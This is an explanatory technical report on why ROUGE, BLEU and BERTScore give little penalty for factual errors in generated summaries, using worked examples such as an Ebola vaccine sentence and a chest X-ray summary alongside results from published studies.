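# Why ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore barely penalise factual errors in generated summaries

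## Summaries, sources and reference texts

Automatic summarisation uses a computer program to condense a text while keeping its main information. Extractive systems copy sentences from the text, while abstractive systems, including today's language models, write new ones. Researchers mostly evaluate a system by comparing its summaries with summaries that people wrote of the same texts. ROUGE, the most common score, measures how many words and word sequences the two summaries share. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, works in a similar way. BERTScore compares embeddings, the vectors of numbers that a neural network assigns to words, so a synonym can count as a near match. Of the summarisation papers surveyed in *References Matter* (2025), a study of how these scores behave, 79% used ROUGE and 44% used BERTScore. The surveyed papers came from three computational linguistics conferences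 in 2023 and 2024.

ROUGE-L can score a false summary of a chest X-ray report above a correct one. Radiologists first write down their findings and then condense them into a short summary. *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary* (Zhang, Merck and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the findings include a pneumothorax (air that has leaked into the space around a lung) and pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) on both sides. The human summary reads "pneumothorax is seen. bilateral pleural effusions continue." One generated summary wrongly states that "no pneumothorax is observed" but repeats the line about the effusions word for word, and it gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another correctly states that "pneumothorax is observed on radiograph" and that the effusions "continue to be seen", but it gets 0.44.

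ROUGE-L depends on the longest series of words that two texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. In the printed example, both generated summaries share the same six words with the human one, and the correct summary scores lower only because it is longer. ROUGE-L penalises the false word "no" the same as any other surplus word. Zhang and colleagues shortened the texts for print, so scores calculated from the printed words differ from the published ones, at about 0.80 for the incorrect summary and 0.63 for the correct one, but the ranking is the same. Errors of this kind are common enough to matter. An earlier study with the same first author found factual errors or inconsistencies in about 30% of a radiology summariser's outputs, and Zhang and colleagues judged that this made the system unusable in practice.

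### Three texts and two questions

The example involves three texts. The source document is the text to summarise, here the radiologist's findings. A person wrote the reference summary, and a program wrote the generated summary. ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore measure how closely the generated summary resembles the reference, not whether the source supports it. None of them takes the source document as an input, so an unsupported statement can lower the score only by making the generated summary less similar to the reference.

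A source can also fully support a summary that looks nothing like the reference. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) discusses a CNN article about smugglers who offer migrants discounts for bringing more passengers onto overcrowded ships. The reference summary is "cnn investigation uncovers the business inside a human smuggling ring". The paper gives "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" as a valid alternative, but it shares no words with the reference, so its ROUGE score is 0.

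Human summaries of the same text also differ a good deal. *References Matter* scored each human summary against the other human summaries of the same text, and the average ROUGE-L on three collections of texts was 28.5, 27.5 and 24.9 out of 100. If careful human work scores in the twenties, a low score is poor evidence that a summary is bad. The X-ray report shows that a high score isn't good evidence of accuracy either.

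### Faithful, factual and hallucinated

A summary is faithful if it contains only what the source document states or implies. It is factual if its content is true, whether or not the source mentions it. A summary can have one property without the other. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which a source says Google was founded in 2001 and a model answers 1998. The answer is factual because 1998 is correct, but it is unfaithful to the source. An answer that repeated 2001 would be faithful but false.

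*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines a hallucination as a span of a summary that the source document does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document do not count. The paper illustrates the definition with a news article about Zac Goldsmith, whom the Conservatives had just chosen as their candidate for mayor of London.

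- An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the source. One system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Khan does appear in the article, as Goldsmith's likely Labour rival.
- An extrinsic hallucination adds material that is absent from the source. Another system dated the election to 2016, a year that appears nowhere in the article.

The year was correct, which makes it a factual hallucination. A third system renamed the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", which is also extrinsic, but false. In the X-ray case, "no pneumothorax" is an intrinsic hallucination because it reverses a finding in the source.

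Researchers disagree about whether it is a fault for a summary to add correct information that is missing from the source. Maynez and colleagues accept hallucinations that are factual and improve the summary, giving the example of a sports report that draws on its writer's knowledge of the game. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, note that most of the literature is warier because the addition can't be verified from the source. Whether an addition causes problems largely depends on how the summary is used. A correct year does a newspaper reader no harm, but a doctor has a problem if the summary gives a diagnosis that the findings don't mention, even if the diagnosis is right.

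Papers also use the same terms differently, which matters when comparing their numbers. Ji and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic when it contradicts the source, while Maynez and colleagues require only that it misuse the source's material. Maynez and colleagues count "Former London mayoral candidate Zac Goldsmith" as intrinsic because the article does not confirm it. Under Ji and colleagues' narrower definition, it would arguably be extrinsic. *The Map of Misbelief* instead defines extrinsic hallucination in relation to the model's training data. The meaning of "factual" also varies: some authors use it for agreement with the source, but Zhang and colleagues' factual accuracy score measures agreement with the reference summary.

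### What the scores are for

The oldest use of a metric is to compare systems. Researchers run each system on the same few hundred or few thousand documents and rank the systems by their average scores.

A metric can also be used to choose which of several outputs generated for the same input to keep. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) used the neural metric COMET to choose among 20 candidate translations of each passage from English into Chinese. The average COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, while the score on chrF, a metric that counts shared character sequences, fell from 43.2 to 39.8. Once a metric has been used to select outputs, its scores for them are no longer an independent measure, and Pombal and colleagues found inflated scores even in other metrics that correlate with it.

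Finally, a metric can serve as a reward, the number that reinforcement learning trains a model to increase. The metric scores the summaries the model writes, and training makes high-scoring summaries more likely. This appealed to researchers because summarisation models ordinarily learn to predict the next word of a reference summary but are then judged by a metric such as ROUGE. Training on the metric directly removes that mismatch. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, traces this idea through translation, image captioning and summarisation in the second half of the 2010s, when the rewards were mostly overlap metrics. He argues that evaluation metrics do the same job as today's reward models, which score the outputs of large language models during training, since both take in a generated text and return a number for its quality. Yet researchers in the two fields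 rarely cite each other.

When researchers use a metric to compare systems, its mistakes on single summaries may cancel out in the average. They don't cancel out when the metric is used to choose among candidate summaries. If the two generated X-ray summaries were the candidates, ROUGE-L would select the one that denies the pneumothorax. Using the metric as a reward has the same problem, since training acts on the scores of individual outputs.

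Researchers test a metric by asking people to rate the summaries it scored, then computing how well the ratings and scores agree. Pearson correlation measures how closely the paired values follow a straight line, from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it is 1 whenever the metric and the people put the summaries in the same order. *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity*, a medical statistics paper, gives an example in which one quantity always rises with the other, but along a curve, so Spearman correlation is 1 while Pearson correlation is only 0.78.

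### XSum and CNN/DailyMail

Much of the evidence about these metrics comes from two collections of news articles. In *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) built one of them, XSum, from 226,711 BBC articles published between 2010 and 2017. BBC articles often begin with a single introductory sentence, usually written by the article's author. XSum uses that sentence as the reference summary and the rest of the article as the source document. In one example, the article reports the deaths of a middle-aged man and a young girl near Lisbon, while the reference has "a man and a child" and "a beach in Portugal", so a system has to reword the article and make inferences from it to produce a similar sentence.

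Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues originally created CNN/DailyMail to test reading comprehension (*Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, 2015). They collected articles from the two news sites, along with the bullet points the publishers print beside them, and turned the bullet points into fill-in-the-blank questions. Other researchers later joined each article's bullet points into a reference summary, usually three or four sentences long.

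Narayan and colleagues measured how much the references in each collection differ from their articles. They also scored a trivial system that copies the first sentence of an XSum article, the first three of a CNN article or the first four of a Daily Mail article. ROUGE-1 is the variant of ROUGE that counts single words.

| | XSum | CNN | Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 226,711 | 92,579 | 219,506 |
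| Average article length (words) | 431 | 761 | 653 |
| Average reference length (words) | 23 | 46 | 55 |
| Reference words absent from the article | 36% | 17% | 17% |
| Reference word pairs absent from the article | 83% | 54% | 54% |
| ROUGE-1 for copying the opening (out of 100) | 16.3 | 29.2 | 40.7 |

About five in six words in the CNN/DailyMail references also occur in the article, but the publishers seldom copied whole sentences. See and colleagues found that only 1.3% of reference sentences are verbatim article sentences, whereas the summariser they trained on these references copied whole sentences 35% of the time. The first three sentences of the article scored 40.3 on ROUGE-1, higher than their best model's 39.5. A system that copies full sentences has little opportunity to hallucinate, so on CNN/DailyMail a cautious system can be faithful and still get a good overlap score.

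The references also have weaknesses. *References Matter* describes a test on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, for each of which crowd workers had written ten more summaries. The publishers' bullet points, which serve as the dataset's references, almost always scored lower on word overlap with those ten summaries than the systems' outputs did.

XSum has a more serious defect, which is that its source documents can fail to support their references. It uses an article's opening sentence as the reference and the rest as the source document, but journalists may put facts in the opening sentence that the rest of the article never repeats. Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators check the references for 500 XSum articles. In 76.9% of them, all three agreed on at least one hallucinated word, and most of these hallucinations were extrinsic. Maynez and colleagues still presumed the references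 to be factual.

They also argued that if systems hallucinate on XSum, which has one-sentence summaries, they will surely do so on collections with longer ones. That inference looks shaky, because the high rates on XSum may be partly due to the dataset itself. Ji and colleagues name this kind of mismatch between source and reference as a main cause of hallucination, since a model trained on such pairs learns to add information that isn't in the source.

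The mismatch affects the scores as well as the models. The reference summary for the Goldsmith article also contains "2016", which the article does not support. A system that supplies the year therefore matches one more word of the reference, which raises its overlap score.

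## How ROUGE and BLEU count shared words, and why one false word costs little

Overlap scores have short formulas, so the effect of a single word such as "2016" can be worked out by hand. Most of these formulas count the n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that two texts share. For example, "Ebola" is a 1-gram and "in 2019" is a 2-gram, or word pair.

### ROUGE

Chin-Yew Lin built ROUGE for the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of evaluations in which systems summarised the same documents at set lengths, from about 10 words to 400. Human judges scored each summary's coverage, meaning how much of the expected content it contained. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) tested 17 ways of counting shared words by how closely the systems' average scores on each one correlated with their average coverage scores. A summary can cover the expected content well and still add something false.

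ROUGE-N compares the n-grams of the generated summary with those of the reference:

- Recall = shared n-grams ÷ n-grams in the reference
- Precision = shared n-grams ÷ n-grams in the generated summary
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts word pairs. Lin's ROUGE package emphasised recall, which suits measuring coverage. DUC set the summary lengths, so a system had little room to raise its recall by writing more. Researchers now usually report F1, which also penalises surplus words. F1 is twice the number of shared n-grams divided by the total number of n-grams in both texts.

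ROUGE-L uses the same three formulas but replaces the number of shared n-grams with the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, and divides by the number of words in each text. Lin showed why this helps with the reference "police killed the gunman". The sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share three words and one word pair with the reference, so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 give them the same scores. The longest common subsequence is "police the gunman" for the first and "the gunman" for the second, which gives recall of 3/4 and 2/4. ROUGE-S, which counts every shared pair of words in the same order, however far apart, separates the sentences further, at 3/6 and 1/6.

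So Lin knew that word counting could miss a reversal of who did what to whom. He also listed synonyms, paraphrases and grammatical structure as future work.

### BLEU

Kishore Papineni, Salim Roukos, Todd Ward and Wei-Jing Zhu developed BLEU at IBM in 2001 to score machine translation, on the principle that a translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. This principle is easier to defend for translation than for summarisation, because people summarising an article have to decide what to leave out, while translators have to express the whole sentence.

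BLEU starts from precision, which on its own is easy to exploit. Papineni and colleagues gave the example of a "translation" that consists of the word "the" seven times. All seven words occur in the reference "the cat is on the mat", so plain precision is perfect. BLEU therefore clips the count, giving a word credit only as many times as it occurs in a reference, which here leaves 2/7. It calculates clipped precision for runs of one, two, three and four words (p₁ to p₄) and combines them:

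BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 when the generated text is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) when it is shorter, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the generated text. Without this penalty, a system could score well by generating only the few words most likely to match. Because the formula multiplies the four precisions, a single zero makes the whole score zero. This hardly matters over a large test set, because BLEU adds up the counts for all the sentences before calculating the precisions, but a single sentence often shares no four-word run with its reference and so scores zero.

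### One wrong year

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) illustrates kinds of factual error with a short text about vaccines. According to this text, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the initial outbreak in 2014. One of the paper's false summaries gives the year of approval as 2014.

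Suppose the reference is "The first vaccine for Ebola was approved by the FDA in 2019". All scores for this sentence and its variants were calculated for this report. The calculations ignore capitalization, split the text into words at spaces, and use F1 for ROUGE.

The reference and the false summary each have 12 words and 11 word pairs. Eleven of the words match, so ROUGE-1 recall, precision and F1 are all 11/12, or 0.92. Only the last word pair differs, so ROUGE-2 is 10/11, or 0.91. BLEU's precisions for sequences of one to four words are 11/12, 10/11, 9/10 and 8/9. Their product is 2/3, and the BLEU score is the fourth root of that, 0.90.

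A faithful paraphrase, "US regulators cleared the initial Ebola vaccine in 2019", shares five of its nine words with the reference: "the", "Ebola", "vaccine", "in" and "2019". Recall is 5/12 and precision is 5/9, so F1 is 10/21, or 0.48. The only shared word pair is "in 2019", so ROUGE-2 is 2/19, or 0.11. No run of three words matches, so BLEU is zero.

| Generated summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
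|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong year: "2014" for "2019" | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Negation: "was not approved" | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Opposite verb: "rejected" for "approved" | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Faithful paraphrase | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

The negation scores highest on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. Adding "not" leaves every word of the reference in place, so recall stays at 1.0, and F1 drops only because the sentence is one word longer. ROUGE-2 and BLEU drop more, since "not" splits the pair "was approved". Their scores are also lower for "rejected" than for "2014", but only because "rejected" is in the middle of the sentence and belongs to two word pairs, while "2014" comes last and belongs to one. If the sentence had opened with "In 2019", the wrong year would have broken two pairs as well.

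Reversing the roles in a sentence can leave its ROUGE-1 score unchanged. If the reference is "Labour beat the Conservatives", then "the Conservatives beat Labour" contains exactly the same words and scores 1.0. ROUGE-2 drops to 1/3, because "the Conservatives" is the only pair of adjacent words the two sentences share, and ROUGE-L drops to 1/2. But the true sentence "the Conservatives lost to Labour" scores 0.67 on ROUGE-1, 0.29 on ROUGE-2 and 0.44 on ROUGE-L, lower than the false one on all three. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L penalise changes in word order, which a correct rewording can cause just as easily as an error.

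### Why the penalty is small

In *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) attribute the problem to overlap metrics weighting every part of a text equally, although a small fraction of the n-grams may carry most of the meaning. In the Ebola sentence, the year of the approval counts as much as each "the".

The penalty also shrinks as summaries get longer. If a summary has the same number of words as its reference, n, replacing one matching word with a false one lowers ROUGE-1 by 1/n. With the average reference lengths given earlier, that is 4.3 points out of 100 for XSum, 2.2 for CNN and 1.8 for the Daily Mail. These drops are small compared with the variation in scores between human summaries. When *References Matter* scored human summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles against each other, the highest and lowest ROUGE-1 scores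 for the same article differed by about 35 points on average.

Even 1/n is often too high an estimate, because it assumes that the false word replaced a matching one. See and colleagues' best model scored 39.5 on CNN/DailyMail. At that score, about three in five words in a summary as long as its reference match nothing in the reference. If one of those words is wrong, correcting it may not change the score.

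Rewording can lower the score more than a factual error does. A proper paraphrase changes most of the words in a sentence, and each change can lose a match, whereas changing one word is enough to reverse the meaning. *Towards Neural Similarity Evaluators* (Kané, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2019) tested BLEU and ROUGE on 300 sentences from a collection that pairs each sentence with others it implies, contradicts or leaves open. The two metrics were much worse at ranking these than a neural network trained on human similarity ratings.

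Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) ran a broader test in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*. They wrote 34 templates that each alter a text in one respect, for example by turning "Cameron is the director of Titanic" into "Kate is the director of Titanic". They then asked people how much each alteration should change the score. For several alterations, the scores from the 25 metrics they studied did not match people's judgements. The Titanic example keeps five of its six words, so its ROUGE-1 score would be 0.83.

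The source document doesn't affect the penalty either. "2014" would lose the same match if 2014 were the year in the source and the reference were wrong.

### More references, stems and synonyms

Much of the problem comes from comparing a summary with one person's wording, so collecting more references helps in some ways. Lin found that ROUGE agreed more closely with human judgments when it used several references instead of one. *References Matter* found that with a single reference, the ranking of systems by ROUGE or BLEU could change considerably depending on whose summary was used. A second reference worded like the Ebola paraphrase would also raise that paraphrase's score.

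Adding references doesn't increase the penalty for errors. When ROUGE takes the best match among the references, as it often does, an extra reference can raise a false summary's score but never lower it. BLEU can even give credit for the false word itself, because an n-gram counts as a match if it appears in any reference. If we add a second, accurate reference, "The FDA approved an Ebola vaccine five years after the outbreak in 2014", then "2014" and "in 2014" both count as matches, and the BLEU score of the summary with the wrong year rises from 0.90 to 0.95.

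Collecting enough reference summaries is also expensive. Lin cites work by van Halteren and Teufel, who needed 40 to 50 summaries of one text before the consensus among them stabilised, while XSum has one per article.

Lin's package can also reduce words to their stems, so that "kill" matches "killed". METEOR, a metric from machine translation, also matches synonyms. Both methods can reduce the penalty for rewording, but stemming doesn't change the Ebola paraphrase's score because it produces no new matches with the reference. Matching synonyms would raise the paraphrase's ROUGE-1 score from 0.48 to 0.67 if the dictionary paired "cleared" with "approved" and "initial" with "first", but this is still well below the scores of all three false summaries. Neither method detects factual errors, and stemming can hide them. In Lin's police example, stemming raises the ROUGE-1 score of "the gunman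 kill police" from 3/4 to a perfect score.

### Weighting the words that matter

An apparent fix for equal weighting is to make important words count for more. Lin's package has another option that does this crudely, by deleting stop words, the very common words such as "the" and "by". A subtler way is to weight n-grams by how often they occur, as Bogdan Babych and Anthony Hartley did in a 2004 version of BLEU listed in *N-Gram Matching Metrics*, a bibliography page on machine translation.

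The next table applies both ideas to the Ebola summaries, using F1 for single-word overlap. The first column leaves out "the", "for", "was", "by", "in" and "not". The second keeps every word but counts "Ebola", "FDA", "US" and the years five times each, an arbitrary weight for illustration. The last two columns show the share of each summary's words and word pairs that occur anywhere in Pagnoni and colleagues' source text, without using the reference.

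| Generated summary | Without stop words | Names and years weighted | Words found in source | Word pairs found in source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong year | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Negation | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Opposite verb | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Faithful paraphrase | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.25 |

Deleting stop words doubles the penalty for the wrong year, from 1/12 to 1/6, but removes the penalty for the negation, because standard lists of stop words usually include "not". The weighting raises the penalty for the wrong year still further, but lowers the penalties for "rejected" and "not" below their plain ROUGE-1 levels, because ordinary words now make up a smaller share of the total. A metric of this kind would be useful for catching wrong names and dates, but a poor choice for radiology reports, where the error that matters may be the word "no".

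*Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) describes a method by Nan and colleagues that measures whether the source supports the named entities in a summary, such as people, places and organisations. For the article about Zac Goldsmith, a check like this should flag "Nigel Goldsmith", whom the article never mentions. It would pass "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", because both Khan and London appear in the article. If it counted dates as entities, it would flag the correct year 2016 but pass the wrong year in the Ebola summary, because that source mentions 2014 as the year of the outbreak. The check can therefore catch extrinsic hallucinations that involve a name, but it can't detect when a summary attaches a name from the source to the wrong fact.

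### Counting overlap with the source

The last two columns of the table compare the summaries with the source instead of the reference. The summary with the wrong year gets a perfect score for words and word pairs, because "in 2014" occurs in the source. The error lowers the score only when runs of three words are counted, because "FDA in 2014" doesn't occur there. The summaries with the negation and with "rejected" score slightly lower, but only because the source is so short. A full news article will often contain the word "not".

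Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) tried this on a larger scale in *GO FIGURE*. They took 500 articles with their reference summaries from each of several collections, planted up to three errors in each summary, and measured its overlap with the article. On XSum, the unaltered references had an average ROUGE-1 score of 10.61 out of 100, and a summary drawn at random from the collection got 5.44. Wrong names and pronouns lowered the average to no less than 10.33, while negated verbs and reversed adjectives raised it to 10.92. The increase is probably because a one-sentence summary can contain only a small part of an article's words, so an added "not" or "did" that also occurs in the article is one more match.

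ROUGE-2 fell with both kinds of error on all three collections they tested, so Gabriel and colleagues rated it and ROUGE-3 as much better indicators than ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-L. That rating seems too generous for most purposes. On XSum, the planted negations and reversed adjectives lowered the average ROUGE-2 score from 2.56 to 2.52. A difference of 0.04 points may be consistent across 500 summaries, but it is too small to pick out the faulty ones.

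Word matching is better at detecting material from outside the article. Pagnoni and colleagues sorted the errors in 2,250 generated summaries by type and found that ROUGE-L, calculated as usual against the reference, was sensitive mainly to statements that readers could not verify from the article. It did not detect wrong verbs, wrong names or wrong circumstances such as dates.

Researchers still use word overlap to look for hallucinations. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025) aimed to reduce inconsistencies between language models' summaries and the text the user supplies. It measured success partly by how many words the summaries shared with the abstract of the scientific paper being summarised, using ROUGE and METEOR. A summary loses points on such measures for rewording the abstract as well as for contradicting it. The faithful Ebola paraphrase has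 the lowest score in every column of both tables. That includes the two columns that use the source, where a summary made entirely of copied sentences would score 1.0.

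## How BERTScore and sentence embeddings compare texts, and which errors they pass over

Word counting treats "cleared" and "approved" as two unrelated words. In *BERTScore*, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) give an example with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR both score "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the sentence about imported cars means the same as the reference. BERTScore avoids this by comparing vectors instead of spellings.

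### From words to a score

The vectors come from BERT, a language model from Google, or from a later model of the same kind. BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a vector of several hundred numbers for each one. These vectors are contextual, meaning that they depend on the surrounding text. "Bank" gets one vector next to "river" and another next to "loan", whereas older methods gave it the same vector in both places.

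Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Here a · b means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the products. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

BERTScore then takes four steps:

1. Run the reference and the generated summary through the model separately, to get a vector for every token.
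2. Calculate the cosine similarity between each token of one text and each token of the other.
3. For each token, keep only the highest similarity. This is called greedy matching, and several tokens may match the same one.
4. Average these best similarities over the reference's tokens to get recall, and over the generated summary's tokens to get precision. F1 combines the two as in ROUGE.

Two further steps are optional. Rare-word weighting multiplies each token's similarity by −log(share of reference texts that contain the token), then divides the sum by the total weight, so "the" barely affects the score. Raw scores cluster near the top of the scale, so baseline rescaling replaces a score s with (s − b) ÷ (1 − b), where b is the average score of a million pairs of random sentences. This makes the scores easier to read without changing any ranking.

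BERTScore users have to choose a model and one of its layers, since each layer produces its own set of vectors. Zhang and colleagues picked the layers whose scores agreed best with human ratings of translations. On a separate set of translations from 2018, BERTScore agreed with human ratings of individual sentences better than BLEU did in all 14 translation directions.

### The wrong year again

The Ebola reference and the summary that replaces "2019" with "2014" each have 12 words. Suppose eleven words have a similarity of 1.0 with their matches and the two years have a similarity of 0.85. BERTScore precision, recall and F1 are then all (11 + 0.85) ÷ 12, or 0.9875, whereas ROUGE-1 was 0.92. In a real calculation, the other eleven words would score slightly below 1.0, because each word's vector also depends a little on the year.

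ROUGE-1 deducts 1/n for a false word in a summary of n words. BERTScore deducts about (1 − s)/n, where s is the similarity between the false word and the right one. The penalty still shrinks as the summary gets longer, but it also shrinks as the error gets more plausible, so a wrong year lowers the score less than an unrelated word does.

The faithful paraphrase, "US regulators cleared the initial Ebola vaccine in 2019", does much better on BERTScore. If its F1 were 0.93, it would score less than 0.06 below the false summary, compared with 0.44 below on ROUGE-1. It would score higher than the false summary only if its tokens matched the reference with an average similarity above 0.9875, which few rewordings could manage.

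Rescaling doesn't help here. With a baseline of 0.8, the false summary's score becomes 0.94 and the paraphrase's 0.65, so the penalties for the wrong year and for rewording both become five times as large. Rare-word weighting might help more. If the year counted five times as much as any other word, the false summary's unrescaled score would drop to 0.95, but the penalty for a false "not" would shrink, as with ROUGE-1. Zhang and colleagues found that weighting sometimes helped slightly in translation and sometimes not at all, and they left it off for most of their experiments.

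### Why the wrong word resembles the right one

BERT's developers trained it to predict hidden words in a large body of text. In "approved by the FDA in ___", 2014 fits as well as 2019. Words that fit the same gaps tend to get similar vectors. This is useful for synonyms, but it happens just as readily with years, weekdays and politicians' names. It also happens with antonyms such as "approve" and "reject", because regulators do both to the same sorts of things. If a summary has one wrong word, that word also has the same neighbours as the right one, which should make their contextual vectors even more similar.

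Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, list earlier studies that found weaknesses in BERT. BERT can be insensitive to negation and word order, represents numbers imprecisely, handles names unreliably and has limited knowledge of antonyms. Hanna and Bojar point out that these studies used BERT differently from the way BERTScore does, so it was hard to predict how much the weaknesses would affect BERTScore.

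The original BERTScore paper contained some evidence about the errors the metric passes over. Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 translations from German by similarity to a reference, with 1 as the most similar, and looked for cases where BERTScore and people disagreed.

| Reference | Translation | Rank by people | Rank by BERTScore | Rank by BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lack of knowledge of the German language | lack of knowledge of English | 558 | 131 | 313 |
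| Monday night | the night of Tuesday | 413 | 135 | 55 |
| about 5ft 11in tall | about 1,80 metres in size | 124 | 551 | 528 |

People ranked the translation with the wrong language almost last, while BERTScore ranked it in the top quarter. BERTScore ranked the translation with the equivalent height near the bottom. According to the paper's appendix, BERTScore "finds it difficult to detect factual errors".

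Contextual vectors help BERTScore detect some errors that change the order of words. Greedy matching ignores position, so if every word had a fixed vector, "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" would match perfectly. BERTScore can separate them only because each word's vector also depends on the words around it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on sentence pairs, some of them true paraphrases and others with swapped words that change the meaning. A true paraphrase outscored a false one about 69% of the time with BERTScore, 54% with ROUGE-L and 53% with BLEU, where guessing would give 50%.

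### Tests that plant or isolate errors

Hanna and Bojar tested BERTScore on German sentences, each with two good English translations and one or two bad ones. BERTScore succeeded if it rated the two good translations as more similar to each other than a good one was to a bad one. It did so for 75.5% of the sentences, against 36.2% for BLEU. BERTScore's success rate ranged from 100% for mistranslated ambiguous words to 43% for errors in function words such as "or" and 40% for errors in punctuation, though the test set was small.

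Hanna and Bojar's next test comes closer to the problem with summaries. Each example had a faulty machine translation, an editor's correction of it, and an independent human translation. With the independent translation as the reference, BERTScore ranked the corrected version above the faulty one at least 97% of the time for every type of error. The researchers then made the corrected version the reference and tested whether BERTScore ranked the independent translation above the faulty one, which closely resembled the reference. It did so only 44% to 50% of the time for six of the seven error types, and 73% of the time for the seventh, untranslated words. BLEU did so less than 13% of the time throughout.

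That second arrangement, like the Ebola example, compares a false near-copy with a correct text in different words. BERTScore did no better than chance, because differences in style lowered the score as much as the errors did.

Gabriel and colleagues also ran BERTScore on the summaries in which they had planted errors, again comparing each summary with its article. Besides the two news collections, they used SAMSum, a set of chat conversations and their summaries.

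| Average BERTScore (out of 100) | XSum | CNN/DailyMail | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered reference summary | 83.76 | 84.36 | 84.60 |
| One wrong name or pronoun | 83.53 | 84.13 | 84.42 |
| Up to three wrong names or pronouns | 83.21 | 83.77 | 84.13 |
| Up to three other errors, such as negated verbs | 83.26 | 83.90 | 84.07 |
| Summary of an unrelated text | 80.08 | 78.16 | 80.79 |

Unlike ROUGE-1, BERTScore fell with every kind of error on every collection. The correlation between the number of errors and the average score was about −1.00, and Gabriel and colleagues counted BERTScore among the metrics that generally perform well. But a correlation of −1.00 only means that the average fell in a straight line, which can be almost flat. On XSum, up to three wrong names lowered the score by 0.55 points, about 15% of the gap between the scores of the true summary and a summary of an unrelated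 article. One wrong name lowered it by 6% of that gap.

Other differences between summaries easily hide a penalty this small. Gabriel and colleagues also marked the errors in 250 model-written summaries for each of two collections, XSum and SAMSum. The correlation between BERTScore and the errors was −0.17 on XSum, which is weak but in the right direction, and 0.03 on SAMSum.

The finding also holds for longer texts with more errors. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to put a factual error into every sentence of a set of reference summaries, changing as few words as possible. ROUGE-L and BERTScore barely fell, while the paper's own fact-checking metric fell significantly.

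Antonyms cause a similar problem. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) examined translations of emotional text, in which one wrong word can turn praise into complaint. Translations from Arabic and Spanish with such a critical error averaged only 8 points lower on BERTScore than those without one. Nonsense translations scored far lower, so BERTScore did penalise texts that had lost their subject altogether.

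Training can close some of these gaps. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) retrained a sentence-embedding model and BLEURT, a neural metric trained on human ratings, on examples of negation. Both clearly outperformed their original versions on negated sentences and kept their performance on other errors. But neither detected when words had swapped places, so training on one type of error seems to fix only that type.

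The results of such tests depend on how far a score must fall for the metric to pass. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) damaged texts in many ways and passed a metric if its average score fell at all. They list BERTScore's F1 as failing on only one kind of damage, cutting off part of the text. A metric that took off 0.0125 for every wrong year would pass a test like this but would be of little use for deciding which of two summaries to trust.

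### Comparing with the source instead

Researchers can also use BERTScore to compare a summary with its source document instead of the reference. Koto, Baldwin and Lau (2020) argue for this approach in *FFCI*. They compared the options on 2,000 XSum summaries from four systems, using faithfulness annotations that Maynez and colleagues had collected. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each score and the human judgements.

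| What the summary is compared with | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Reference summary | 0.199 | 0.128 |
| Whole article | −0.047 | −0.034 |
| Best-matching sentences of the article | 0.361 | 0.178 |
| Best-matching sentences, with model and layer chosen for this task | – | 0.476 |

Replacing the reference with the article made both metrics worse, probably in large part because of the difference in length. Even if all 23 words of an average XSum reference occur in its 431-word article, ROUGE-1 F1 is only 46/454, or 0.10, and a longer summary would score higher whether or not it was accurate. BERTScore's recall has the same problem, because it averages over hundreds of article tokens that a one-sentence summary is too short to cover.

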